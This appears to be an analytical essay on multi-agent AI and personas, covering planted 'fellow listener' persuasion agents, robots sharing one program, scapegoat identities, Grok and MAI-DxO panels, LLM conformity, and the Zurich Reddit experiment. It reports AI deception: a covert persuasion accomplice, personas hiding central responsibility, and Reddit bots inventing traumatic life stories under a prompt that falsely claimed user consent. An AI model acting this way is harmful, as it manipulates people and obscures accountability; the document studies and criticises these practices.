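If people who read the notice said they had heard one opinion but still changed their own opinions as much as people who had not read it, then understanding the notice would not have protected them from the influence. A controller who wanted to avoid that influence would have to use fewer voices. Based on the spread of opinions in the original study, each group would need about 120 people to have a good chance of showing that a notice halved the effect. That is roughly four times as many as Song and colleagues had, but the experiment would still be cheap.

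### A listener whose change of mind was scripted

A controller can also add an agent that joins the audience as a fellow listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI agent that tried to persuade them to eat regular or balanced meals. In three of the four versions, a second agent called Yuu played the fellow listener and raised objections at first. In two of these versions, the software changed Yuu's instructions at the third of five turns, and Yuu began to agree. In the other, Yuu continued to disagree.

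Participants' acceptance of the argument rose sharply at the turn when Yuu gave in. Their attitudes to healthy eating also improved more when Yuu was persuaded than when it held out. The difference was 0.625 points on a five-point scale among participants who had first had a friendly chat with Yuu.

A persuaded Yuu looks much less effective when compared with having no second listener. It did about 0.27 points better than no Yuu if it had chatted with the participant beforehand and about 0.16 points worse if it had not, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clearer finding is that with an unconvinced Yuu, attitudes improved 0.358 points less than when the persuader worked alone. Part of the sharp rise at the third turn may have been a recovery, because Yuu's early objections had kept participants' acceptance below that of people without Yuu.

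Yuu resembles an accomplice whom a street seller plants in the crowd to doubt the product loudly and then buy it. The accomplice is useful because onlookers think a sceptic considered the pitch and could have rejected it. Yuu was not free to reject the persuader's case, because its instructed aim was to help the persuader "to persuade more effectively", even while objecting.

Onlookers usually take the accomplice for an ordinary customer, whereas a robot icon and the label "Dialogue Agent" showed participants that Yuu was a program. But nothing in the interface showed that Yuu was working for the other side. Yuu's instructions were to build trust in the friendly chat beforehand and not to reveal that persuasion would follow. In one transcript, Yuu tells a participant that it keeps old towels and T-shirts for cleaning because it can't bear to throw them away. Few people would believe this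 of a program, but the remark helps to present Yuu as a companion with the same weaknesses as the participant.

The cause was good, and participants may have welcomed the encouragement. But someone selling loans could use the same arrangement, and the borrower would be misled in the same way about why the other listener had changed its mind.

### Groups that mix people and AI

In all these experiments, participants could tell which speakers were AI, which people online often can't do. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 24 in which the share of AI agents ranged from none to 75%. Players knew that a partner might be AI but not how many of the group were. The task involved wording rather than opinions. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and earned more money the more similar their descriptions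 were.

Afterwards, players looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. After adjusting for how similar the descriptions were, players were 0.463 points less willing on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was AI. This gap shrank as the share of agents rose, and it reversed in the group that was 75% AI, where players were 0.884 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. Yet people in that group agreed less with the description their group finally settled on than people in the group with the fewest agents did.

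Chen and colleagues conclude that people went along with the AI descriptions, which they didn't much like, because those had become the group's norm. That may be right, but players also earned money by matching their partners, which is a good reason to adopt a common phrase whoever wrote it. The reversal rests on only six people, since the other 18 players were agents. There also seems to have been just one group at each share of AI, and another group might have behaved differently. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) studied actual opinions in networks of 25. They found that half-human, half-AI networks ended up less polarised than all-human ones, but they call their results preliminary.

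The agents in the description game were not told to agree on a particular phrase. They ran on the same model, so they began with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did from round to round. In the group that was 75% AI, this pulled the common description towards triangles and squares, whereas groups led by people had talked about a sitting rabbit. Knowing that 18 of the 24 players were copies of one model would have helped the players judge how much a phrase's popularity meant.

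## Robots that share one control program but act as individuals

The agents in the experiments so far had at most a name, a voice and a picture. A robot also has a body. People are used to each body having its own mind, so two robots in a room look like two separate parties, even though one program may be running both.

Engineers have practical reasons for building robots this way. In an example from *Design, Performance, and Perception of Robot Identity*, by Jackson, Bejarano and colleagues, a wheeled robot carries the computing hardware for itself and a drone, which keeps the drone light. Robots that share software can also pass on commands and report what the others see. *Identity Performance in Multi-Robot Distributed Systems*, by Williams, Ayers and colleagues, applied this idea in 2020 to Gateway, a space station that NASA was then planning to put in orbit around the Moon. Human crews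 would visit for short periods, and free-flying robots called Astrobees would look after the station the rest of the time. Williams and colleagues regard the station and its robots as one system with a single "mind", meaning the computation that governs its behaviour, and several bodies, each with a name that people gave it.

Suppose Astrobee 2 detects a leak while an astronaut is working beside a different Astrobee. The system can give the warning through the nearby robot or through the station itself. Either can announce the leak without naming a source, attribute the news to Astrobee 2, or speak as Astrobee 2 ("This is Astrobee 2"). All of these warnings report the leak accurately, and naming Astrobee 2 tells the astronaut whose sensors found it. But the names may also lead the astronaut to ask the nearby robot whether it agrees, and its "yes" adds no evidence unless it has its own sensor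 reading.

Williams and colleagues call this identity performance. On their account, the robots' separate identities are a show for people's benefit, and the system can drop it at any time.

### Matching minds to bodies

In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment* (2019), Luria, Reig and colleagues acted out scenes with participants to test their reactions to different ways of matching minds to bodies. In the familiar one-for-one arrangement, each body has its own mind. In a one-for-all system, a single mind runs several bodies at once. Co-embodiment puts several minds in one body, and re-embodiment moves one mind from body to body, as when the same assistant greets a customer at a kiosk and then speaks from the car. Participants were comfortable with assistants that moved between bodies, but had concerns about such non-human behaviour in situations that called for expertise or concentration.

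These terms can describe either how the software works or how the robots appear to users. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a one-for-all system can appear to be one-for-one if each body has a name. The developer knows about the mismatch, but users have to guess how the system works from what they see and hear.

People guess how robots are related largely from the robots' names and voices. Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, in *You Had Me at Hello*, showed 166 people animated storyboards in which three robots introduced themselves at a help desk. The researchers sorted people's descriptions of how the robots were related. When each robot had its own name and voice, 46% of the descriptions that implied some relationship treated the robots as unconnected individuals, and 2% treated them as a single being. When the robots shared a name and voice, the figures were 8% and 27%.

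Language models have made it easy to create convincing individuals. In *M2HRI*, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two small humanoid robots of the same model on GPT-4o-mini. They gave each robot its own memory and a score from 1 to 5 on each of five personality traits. The software turned these scores into phrases such as "extremely outgoing" in the robot's prompt. People who watched videos of the robots rated their personalities as clearly different on four of the five traits, with averages above 4.4 out of 5. An orchestrator scored how suitable each robot was to speak next, and without it the robots tended to talk over each other. The polite turn-taking that made them seem like two considerate individuals therefore came from a component they shared, although each robot composed its own replies.

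Some robots also talk to each other aloud when they have no need to. Tan, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *From One to Another*, had 36 people ask a stationary robot for directions, and the robot summoned a wheeled one to guide them. The two coordinated wirelessly, but for some participants the stationary robot also recited the request aloud. People responded better to this than to a silent exchange. In an earlier experiment that Tan and colleagues describe, people called covert communication between robots "creepy".

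The recital misleads the visitor about how the information travels, but it accurately tells them what the second robot has learned. This seems a good trade, provided the robots don't silently exchange other personal details that the visitor would want to know about.

### Trust in a name and trust in a machine

When several named robots share a program, it is unclear what a person who trusts "the robot" is trusting. Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) proposed deconstructed trustee theory, which holds that people can trust a robot's body (the physical machine) more or less than its identity (the persona that speaks through it). The theory predicts that trust in the two may diverge when people learn that an identity can move between bodies, and may diverge further when people see a blameworthy act.

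To test the theory in an online study, the researchers showed 210 people a video of two simulated Astrobees, a yellow one called Honey and a purple one called Bumble. Bumble flew away, and the yellow robot later delivered news of an air leak. Some participants heard that Bumble had discovered the leak, and others that Bumble had caused it. The yellow robot spoke either in Honey's voice or in Bumble's, as if Bumble had taken over its body. Participants rated each body and each identity separately.

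Participants considered Honey more reliable than the yellow body it spoke from. When Bumble's voice took over that body, they were less likely to think a person could sensibly trust the body's abilities. When Bumble caused the leak, trust in Bumble fell further than trust in the purple machine. The evidence for some of these effects was weak, and other predicted effects did not appear.

The robots' names may have affected the answers, since "Honey" sounds warm and "Bumble" sounds incompetent. In *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, Bejarano and Williams therefore repeated the experiment with 189 people and robots called Andrew and Tyler or Sarah and Lauren. They did not reproduce the first two results, but they did reproduce the result about blame, for both reliability and capability. The data were about 100 times as likely if the effect was real as if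 it was not.

Asking people to rate a robot's body and identity separately may prompt them to give different answers. But participants answered the same questions whether the robot had found the leak or caused it, so the questions alone can't explain why the ratings differed more when it had caused the leak. The evidence therefore best supports a fairly narrow version of the theory, in which people separate the identity from the body mainly when something has gone wrong.

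If the robots share a control program, distrusting them by name is unhelpful. A faulty sensor or a jammed motor belongs to one body, but a bad decision comes from software that every body runs. Viewers lost the most trust in the name, even though the name and voice are the parts least likely to have caused a leak. They may have used the name to mean "whoever decided this", which works well for people but badly for personas that share the software making the decisions.

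Blame also spread to the yellow robot, which reported the leak. Bejarano and Williams found that people trusted it less when it told them about damage its partner had done, and they compare this to shooting the messenger.

*No Name, No Voice, Less Trust* (Bejarano and Williams, 2023), a follow-up with 94 people, studied how the way a group of robots presents itself affects which members people trust. People put less trust in robots without a name or voice, so they may trust a silent, nameless robot less than a talkative one even when the same program controls both.

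### Benefits, and the risk of discovery

Jackson and colleagues give several reasons for presenting robots as individuals anyway. People already know how to deal with one mind per body, so they may find such robots easier to talk to. Separate identities could also make a group less frightening. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which people found uniform, close-knit groups of robots more threatening than single robots or varied groups. Designers could therefore make centrally controlled robots move at different speeds or along different paths.

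People can get the first benefit, clearer conversation, without being mistaken about the robots. An astronaut can say "Honey, bring me the wrench" while knowing that Honey and Bumble share a program. Lee and Nass's synthetic voices kept their effect after listeners learned how one system produces them all, which suggests that personas can still feel distinct after an explanation. A designer who wants only clearer conversation can therefore disclose the shared control without losing much.

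Varying the robots' movements to make the group look less threatening is harder to defend. If people are uneasy because the robots seem to act as one, and the robots do act as one, the variation hides the fact that people were reacting to. Their fear may still be exaggerated, but telling them what the system can and cannot do would address it without misleading them.

Users may also discover an arrangement that was hidden from them. Jackson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot playing a game seemed to reach for one object and then took another. The rules allowed this and little was at stake, but players trusted the robot less once they had seen that it could deceive them. They also tended to rate it as more intelligent and engaging. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it is weak evidence of how a space crew would feel on learning that its five colleagues were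 one program. Jackson and colleagues leave the question open, and note that some scholars defend benign deception by robots. Telling users at the start would avoid the problem.

### The scapegoat identity

Jackson and colleagues also imagine a system in which each body has its own persona and the central program has another that can speak through any of the bodies. When the system is about to do something people will dislike, it can attribute the act to a "scapegoat identity" and so protect people's opinion of its other personas.

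Jackson and colleagues give the example of a robot that refuses an order. A robot ought to refuse some orders, but people like it less if it misjudges how politely to do so. One body's persona could present the refusal as its own, so that people like the central persona as much as before. If a body did something praiseworthy, the central persona could share the credit. They say this possibility needs testing, and they are concerned with how much people like the system, not with who is legally responsible for it.

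The closest test used a single robot with a camera for a head and a gripper on its arm. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced it to 12 people as one character, Ping, and to 24 others as two, Ping and Pong. Pong had Ping's synthetic voice at a higher pitch. For half of the 24, both characters spoke from the head and shared control of the whole robot. For the other half, Pong spoke from a speaker on the wrist and appeared to control the arm. The robot then made planned mistakes, such as dropping a block while sorting and sweeping the participant's blocks off a table.

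When Pong seemed to control the arm, 8 of 12 people blamed Pong for the sorting mistakes. When the characters shared control, 8 of 12 blamed both characters. The second task showed a similar but weaker pattern that was not statistically significant.

People do direct blame at a persona, but the experiment gives little reason to think that this protects the system. The main analysis found no effect of the arrangement on trust or perceived competence. Moore and colleagues then swapped the answers of four participants who seemed to have confused the two names. In this exploratory analysis, Pong's reliability rating fell from 4.53 to 3.10 on a seven-point scale, while Ping's showed no clear fall. But people who met only Ping also showed no clear loss of trust after the same mistakes, so it isn't obvious that Pong's presence protected Ping.

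Moore and colleagues nonetheless suggest giving failure-prone tasks to a smaller persona so that users keep trusting the whole system. This can be honest if the arm is clumsy and the conversation software is reliable, because "Pong" then names the part to watch. But if the fault lies in something that Ping shares, blaming Pong alone is misleading.

The experiment shows how badly people can misplace blame. Its questionnaire let participants blame Ping, Pong, both or neither. "Neither" was closest to the truth, because the researchers had planned the failures and written Pong's lines. After the second task, only one of the 24 people who had met both characters chose it.

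People usually blame someone to get an explanation, a remedy or better conduct in future. Pong can recite an apology, but it has no money to pay for damage and no power to change the program. Removing Pong would achieve nothing, because the developer could give the same software a new name.

Making one robot the scapegoat for the shared program's failures also misleads users. Suppose five robots do 100 jobs each, and the program fails on one job in fifty, or about 10 of the 500. If the system attributes all ten failures to the robot called Bumble, the other four will appear to have perfect records, but an astronaut who avoids Bumble will still see about one job in fifty fail.

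### Whether companies do the same

A defender of scapegoat identities could reply that companies do this every day, when a spokesperson announces an unpopular decision and takes the abuse while the company carries on. Jackson and colleagues also compare robot groups with corporations, but they do so because the comparison may help users understand a group that has an identity of its own. They note that people can talk only to a corporation's figurehead, not to the corporation itself, whereas they could talk directly to the robots' central program.

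The reply fails for an ordinary spokesperson because she openly represents the company. Angry customers know the company made the decision and can complain to it or sue it. She can also refuse to read the statement, and she can be held responsible for a lie she knowingly tells. Bumble's refusal gives the crew no hint that the decision was made centrally, and Bumble could not have decided anything else.

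A company that blames a junior employee for following the directors' policy is a closer match, but people consider that wrong, so it is a poor precedent. Unlike Bumble, the employee can also protest and produce the emails.

Second brands are a better precedent. A manufacturer may sell its cheaper kettles under another name so that complaints about them don't hurt its main brand, and many buyers never learn of the connection. People mostly tolerate this, but the second name often marks a real difference in the product, and a buyer with a faulty kettle can still hold a company responsible. A robot persona could meet both conditions if it marked a real difference in equipment or task and users knew who was responsible for it.

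When Bumble refuses the order, it could say, "I won't open this hatch. The station's control system decided that, and any robot here would refuse. Mission control can change the rule." Bumble keeps its name and voice, and the astronaut knows where to object. The system gives up the protection a scapegoat was supposed to provide, because an astronaut who resents the refusal will now resent the whole system.

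## AI products that show the user a team of named agents

Some companies advertise their AI product as a team. The user sees several agents, sometimes with names and job titles, and usually knows that they are all AI and come from one company. The user still has to work out how much it means when the agents agree.

### One question, four agents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched a product of this kind in July 2025. As Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), the "heavy" version of its Grok 4 model put several agents to work on hard problems, for $300 a month. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* adds that the agents worked separately and in parallel before comparing their findings. Musk said they chose the best answer by "comparing notes" and not by majority vote.

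Many people know the agents in Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode by name. A guide from the software company Verdent lists a coordinator called Grok (or "Captain") and three specialists: Harper does research, Benjamin handles logic and mathematics, and Lucas argues the contrary case. xAI's developer guide, *Multi Agent*, uses none of these names but confirms the general structure, in which four or sixteen agents discuss a request and a "leader agent" combines their work into one answer.

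Suppose a shopper asks which kettle under $80 will last longest. According to Verdent, the coordinator splits the question into parts. Harper might look up guarantees and repair reports while Benjamin works out the cost per year of use and Lucas looks for evidence against the leading choice. The coordinator then reads their findings, and if Harper's and Benjamin's conflict, it decides which to accept or asks for another check. It then writes the answer. Verdent notes that xAI has not published the rule for settling disagreements.

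Verdent says that users can watch notes from each agent in a live display. But by default, xAI sends developers who build their own products on Grok only the leader's answer and its tool calls, such as web searches. Developers can request the other agents' reasoning and findings, but only in encrypted form. A customer of a shop that used this service would learn of Lucas's objection only if the leader included it in its answer.

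Dividing the work also makes the agents' agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The less their work overlaps, the fewer claims more than one agent has checked. If only Harper read the repair reports, and Benjamin calculated from Harper's figures, any mistake in those figures carries over into Benjamin's results. Four agents contributed to the answer, but only Harper checked how often the kettle breaks.

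### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft has described its diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, in much more detail. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, state plainly that a single language model plays all five doctors on its panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
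- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could rule it out.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel agrees to question the patient, order tests or give a diagnosis. Only Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger are assigned to judge what is wrong with the patient, and both are the same model reading the same findings. The panel's consensus on a diagnosis is therefore very different from five doctors each reaching that diagnosis.

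Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. A separate model had the full case file and revealed a finding only when the panel requested it, and another model graded the final diagnosis. The main tests used OpenAI's o3 reasoning model.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
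|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 playing the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 playing the panel, a cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several o3 panels, with one more choosing among their answers | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 doctors, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The doctors were generalists who worked alone and without reference books, so their score is weak evidence of how a hospital would do. The comparison between o3 and the o3 panel is more useful here. The panel solved about ten more of the 304 cases, which is not a statistically significant gain, but its saving of about $3,100 per case was significant. Most other models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did, and the average gain was 11 percentage points.

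Microsoft published newer results in the journal *Science* in October 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, against 36% for generalists who could use reference materials. A Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), gives the scores for models without the panel. GPT-5 scored 78.9% alone and about four points more with the panel. GPT-5.5 scored 72% alone and almost 87% with the panel. But on cases from emergency departments, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

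None of this isolates the effect of having five characters, because no test compared the panel with a single doctor told to do all five jobs. In the 2025 tests, a prompt of a few lines told the model working alone to order tests, ask enough questions and give a diagnosis. The panel's prompts also told it to rank its hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and consider costs. GPT-5.5, although newer, did worse alone than GPT-5, which suggests that a poor basic prompt was holding it back. If so, part of its 15-point gain came from better instructions, which might have worked as well without the five characters.

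Still, the results support the main argument for such teams, that roles can improve an answer even when one model plays them all. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. In the first round of the panel version, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning inside the hospital. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total of $795. The developers picked this example, so it can't show how often the panel helps. But it shows how a role can help even when the characters aren't independent, because a character's question led to new evidence from the patient, and the value of that evidence doesn't depend on which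 model thought of the question.

### How many opinions a team holds

The value of agreement among the agents, however, depends on whether their errors are related. A standard statistical formula shows roughly how much.

Suppose that *n* agents each estimate how many years a kettle will last. Their estimates have no consistent lean, and each agent's error has the same variance, *v*, which is the average of the squared error. Any two agents' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, the agents always make the same mistake. The variance of the error in the team's average estimate is then

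*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* fully independent agents, it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents who would be as reliable as the team:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.6, four agents count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4. Sixteen agents, the larger of Grok's two settings, count as 16/10, or 1.6. No number of agents would count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the developer could reduce *r* to 0.2, four agents would count as 2.5 and sixteen as 4. Making the agents differ therefore helps much more than adding agents, and xAI charges for the work of every agent it adds.

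At the ratio of three used in the earlier kettle example, four independent sources would take the shopper from even odds to 81 to 1. Four agents that count as 1.4 independent sources would take her only to about 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%. The second figure is approximate because the formula is for averaging estimates, and she is hearing yes-or-no claims.

The correlation has to be between the agents' errors, because agents that are usually right will often agree on the correct answer. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 13.6%, so when one is wrong, there is a 68% chance that the other is too.

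The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary with the task and the models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. (This 60% can't go into the formula as *r*, because it leaves out all the questions that at least one model got right.)

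A kettle site that ran its three advisers on three companies' models would therefore have fewer than three independent opinions. A site that ran all three on one model would probably have fewer still, though it might have more than one. Several o3 panels working separately did better than a single o3 panel, which suggests that repeated attempts by one model can differ in useful ways. Some of that gain may have come from the extra tests the separate panels ordered.

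Developers can also give all the agents the same bias without meaning to. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, users reported when Grok 4 came out that it answered questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by looking up Musk's posts and replying accordingly. If all sixteen agents in a team did this, each would give the user Musk's opinion.

### Agents that follow each other

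Agents can also become less independent during the discussion by adopting one another's answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) tested six recent models for this, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to show which words it preferred. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that other participants, who were invented, had all picked the word it preferred less.

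When the less popular word was one that the model sometimes wrote, one invented participant made the model choose it 22 percentage points more often. Ten participants raised this to 49 points, though most of the increase came with the first five. The models also chose words they had never written 30 points more often if the meaning was close to their favourite, but no more often if the meaning was very different.

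Following the others does little harm in this task, because several words fit each blank. The pattern is more worrying for a team that has to catch mistakes, because a model that resists absurd answers but accepts plausible ones will let through the errors that a second opinion is supposed to find.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on questions with right answers. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models gave up their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the prompt put the others in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it put them in a different group. Even a meaningless division into "blue" and "green" had this effect.

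One of their findings suggests that an official sceptic may do little to stop a team from conforming. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments with people in the 1950s, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, when the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from that group barely changed conformity, which was 16.4% with the ally and 16.7% without. If Grok's agents behave like this, the others might still go along with each other when Lucas is right.

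Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped more, cutting conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% when the prompt mentioned no groups. Agents in products that already use reasoning models may therefore conform less than the main results suggest. Developers can also have every agent commit to an answer before reading the others', as the agents in Grok 4 Heavy reportedly did. Dr. Challenger's role has another advantage, because it includes proposing tests that could prove the favoured diagnosis wrong. A test result can change the diagnosis even if the other characters ignore the argument for ordering the test.

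If Lucas has instructions to object to everything, his dissent is staged, but the reason he gives may still be worth checking. If he searches properly and finds nothing wrong, that is some evidence in the kettle's favour.

### What the user learns about the team

xAI's guide recommends sixteen agents for "comprehensive, multi-perspective analysis". It is open about the leader and the number of agents, but it lists only one supported model and does not warn that agents may share mistakes. A customer could reasonably take "perspectives" to mean separate judgements, when they may be closer to separate search tasks.

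Nori and colleagues clearly stated that one model plays the whole MAI-DxO panel, but some reporters misunderstood. PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare* that the system "does not use a single model" and coordinates several. In Korea, 박 (2026) wrote in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that several AI doctors each present a diagnosis before they debate, but the 2025 paper assigns the list of diagnoses to Dr. Hypothesis alone. Microsoft may have contributed to the confusion, since King and Nori wrote about orchestrating multiple language models in its 2025 announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

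Patients would probably make the same mistake if a hospital told them that "a panel of five AI doctors agrees". That wording discloses the AI and hints at a common controller, but it still encourages people to count five separate opinions. A better notice would be: "One AI model worked through five roles and suggests this diagnosis. The strongest evidence against it is the normal blood count." The second sentence gives the patient and the doctor something they can check.

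The panel also makes it less obvious who is responsible for a decision. If Dr. Stewardship vetoes a scan that would have found a tumour, blaming that "doctor" is as useless as blaming the robot persona Pong. Microsoft wrote the instructions about saving money, and a hospital that used them would have accepted the trade-off between cost and risk. The patient's record should state this and list the tests the system considered and rejected. This may soon matter in practice, as Сизов reports that Microsoft is preparing a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

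### Followers and characters for one user

In entertainment products, the cast of AI characters is often the main attraction. The developer Michael Sayman launched SocialAI in 2024. The app looks like a social network, but every account except the user's own is AI. Users choose the kinds of followers they want, such as supporters, sceptics or trolls, and these followers reply to everything the user posts.

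The app's premise makes it clear that no other people are present, so users are unlikely to mistake the replies for public opinion. Users also have some control over the replies. If someone picks supporters and then receives forty compliments, the compliments mostly reflect her choice. They may still affect her, just as the AI groups in the earlier experiments affected people who knew they were talking to AI. An honest version of the app could display "You asked for supportive followers" next to the replies to remind her of her choice.

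Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have written, and in 2023 it added group chats with several characters. In late 2024 the company said every chat would include a reminder that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. It also added warnings against relying on characters with titles such as "therapist" or "doctor" for professional advice.

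These notices cover AI disclosure well, and they suit a story in which a detective and a vampire argue about a murder. They are less helpful to a lonely user who asks three characters whether to leave her husband. Different people may have written the characters' descriptions, so the company doesn't decide everything they say, but its service generates all three replies. If the second and third characters can read the first one's answer, they may just agree with it. An extra line in group chats would address this: "These characters run on the same service and can see each other's replies, so their agreement is not a second opinion."

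## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts to post AI-written text on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum with almost four million members. Unlike SocialAI users, who know that their followers are programs, the forum's members were not told, although its rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a point called a delta.

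The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished posting. They apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject's importance had made the study "crucial". The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the forum's members what had happened (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*).

### How the system wrote and chose replies

The researchers describe their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A language model first screened new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after 2023. Software then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

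- In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments, and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model acting as judge compared them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it appeared.

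404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt used to guess users' personal traits. The prompt falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and instructed the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes another prompt, which banned "lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

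The models used that permission freely. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another wrote against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also list accounts that posed as a trauma counsellor and as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

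The team started 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which let them keep posting but hid what they wrote from other users. The other 13 continued posting. The moderators estimated the total at about 1,700 comments.

### What the results are worth

The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta. They also ranked each condition against individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

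| Replies | Share earning a delta | Plausible range | Members with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

Personalised replies did only 1.2 points better than generic ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experiment therefore did not show any benefit from its most intrusive step, building a profile of each poster.

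The comparison with human members is weak, mainly because the AI could invent a life to suit each argument, which an honest member could not do. Willison points out that the result may show only that debaters who make up personal stories beat those who don't, whether or not they are machines.

The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later removed. If people who changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, this would inflate the AI's score, and the draft doesn't indicate that the human figures were filtered the same way. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. If the excluded posts produced none, the AI's rate across all 1,061 would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure but much lower than the reported rate. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research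 Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that some of the "human" comments may also have come from AI.

These questions will probably remain open because the researchers abandoned the paper. They first refused the moderators' request not to publish, then gave way after the public outcry and closed access to the draft. But the general finding that AI can be more persuasive than people now has much stronger support. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people in which AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters.

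### Three different wrongs

Most of the public criticism treated the experiment as a single offence, but it involved at least three, and they need different remedies.

The team hid that AI wrote the comments. Members had joined what the moderators call "a decidedly human space", and the team ignored the terms on which they took part. An AI label would have fixed this. For some comments, though, the missing label made little difference to whether the argument was sound. For example, the strength of the claim that paying physics teachers more would cause resentment among their colleagues depends on the reasons for it, whoever writes it.

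Invented experience is different because the reader has to rely on the witness. The supposed shelter worker had "seen firsthand" how a certain way of talking about men and women hurt vulnerable people. Coming from a real shelter worker, this would be some evidence about what happens in shelters, but it was no evidence here because the worker was invented. Keeping quiet about the AI misled people, but the claim of firsthand experience was a false statement, and it would have been just as false if a person without that experience had typed it.

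An AI label would not have made it true either. Willison recalls that Meta's AI once told a Facebook group, in a post clearly labelled as AI, that it had a child in a New York school programme. The distinction in the Zurich prompt also makes little sense, because a person's past experiences are real events, and a model that invents them is lying about real events.

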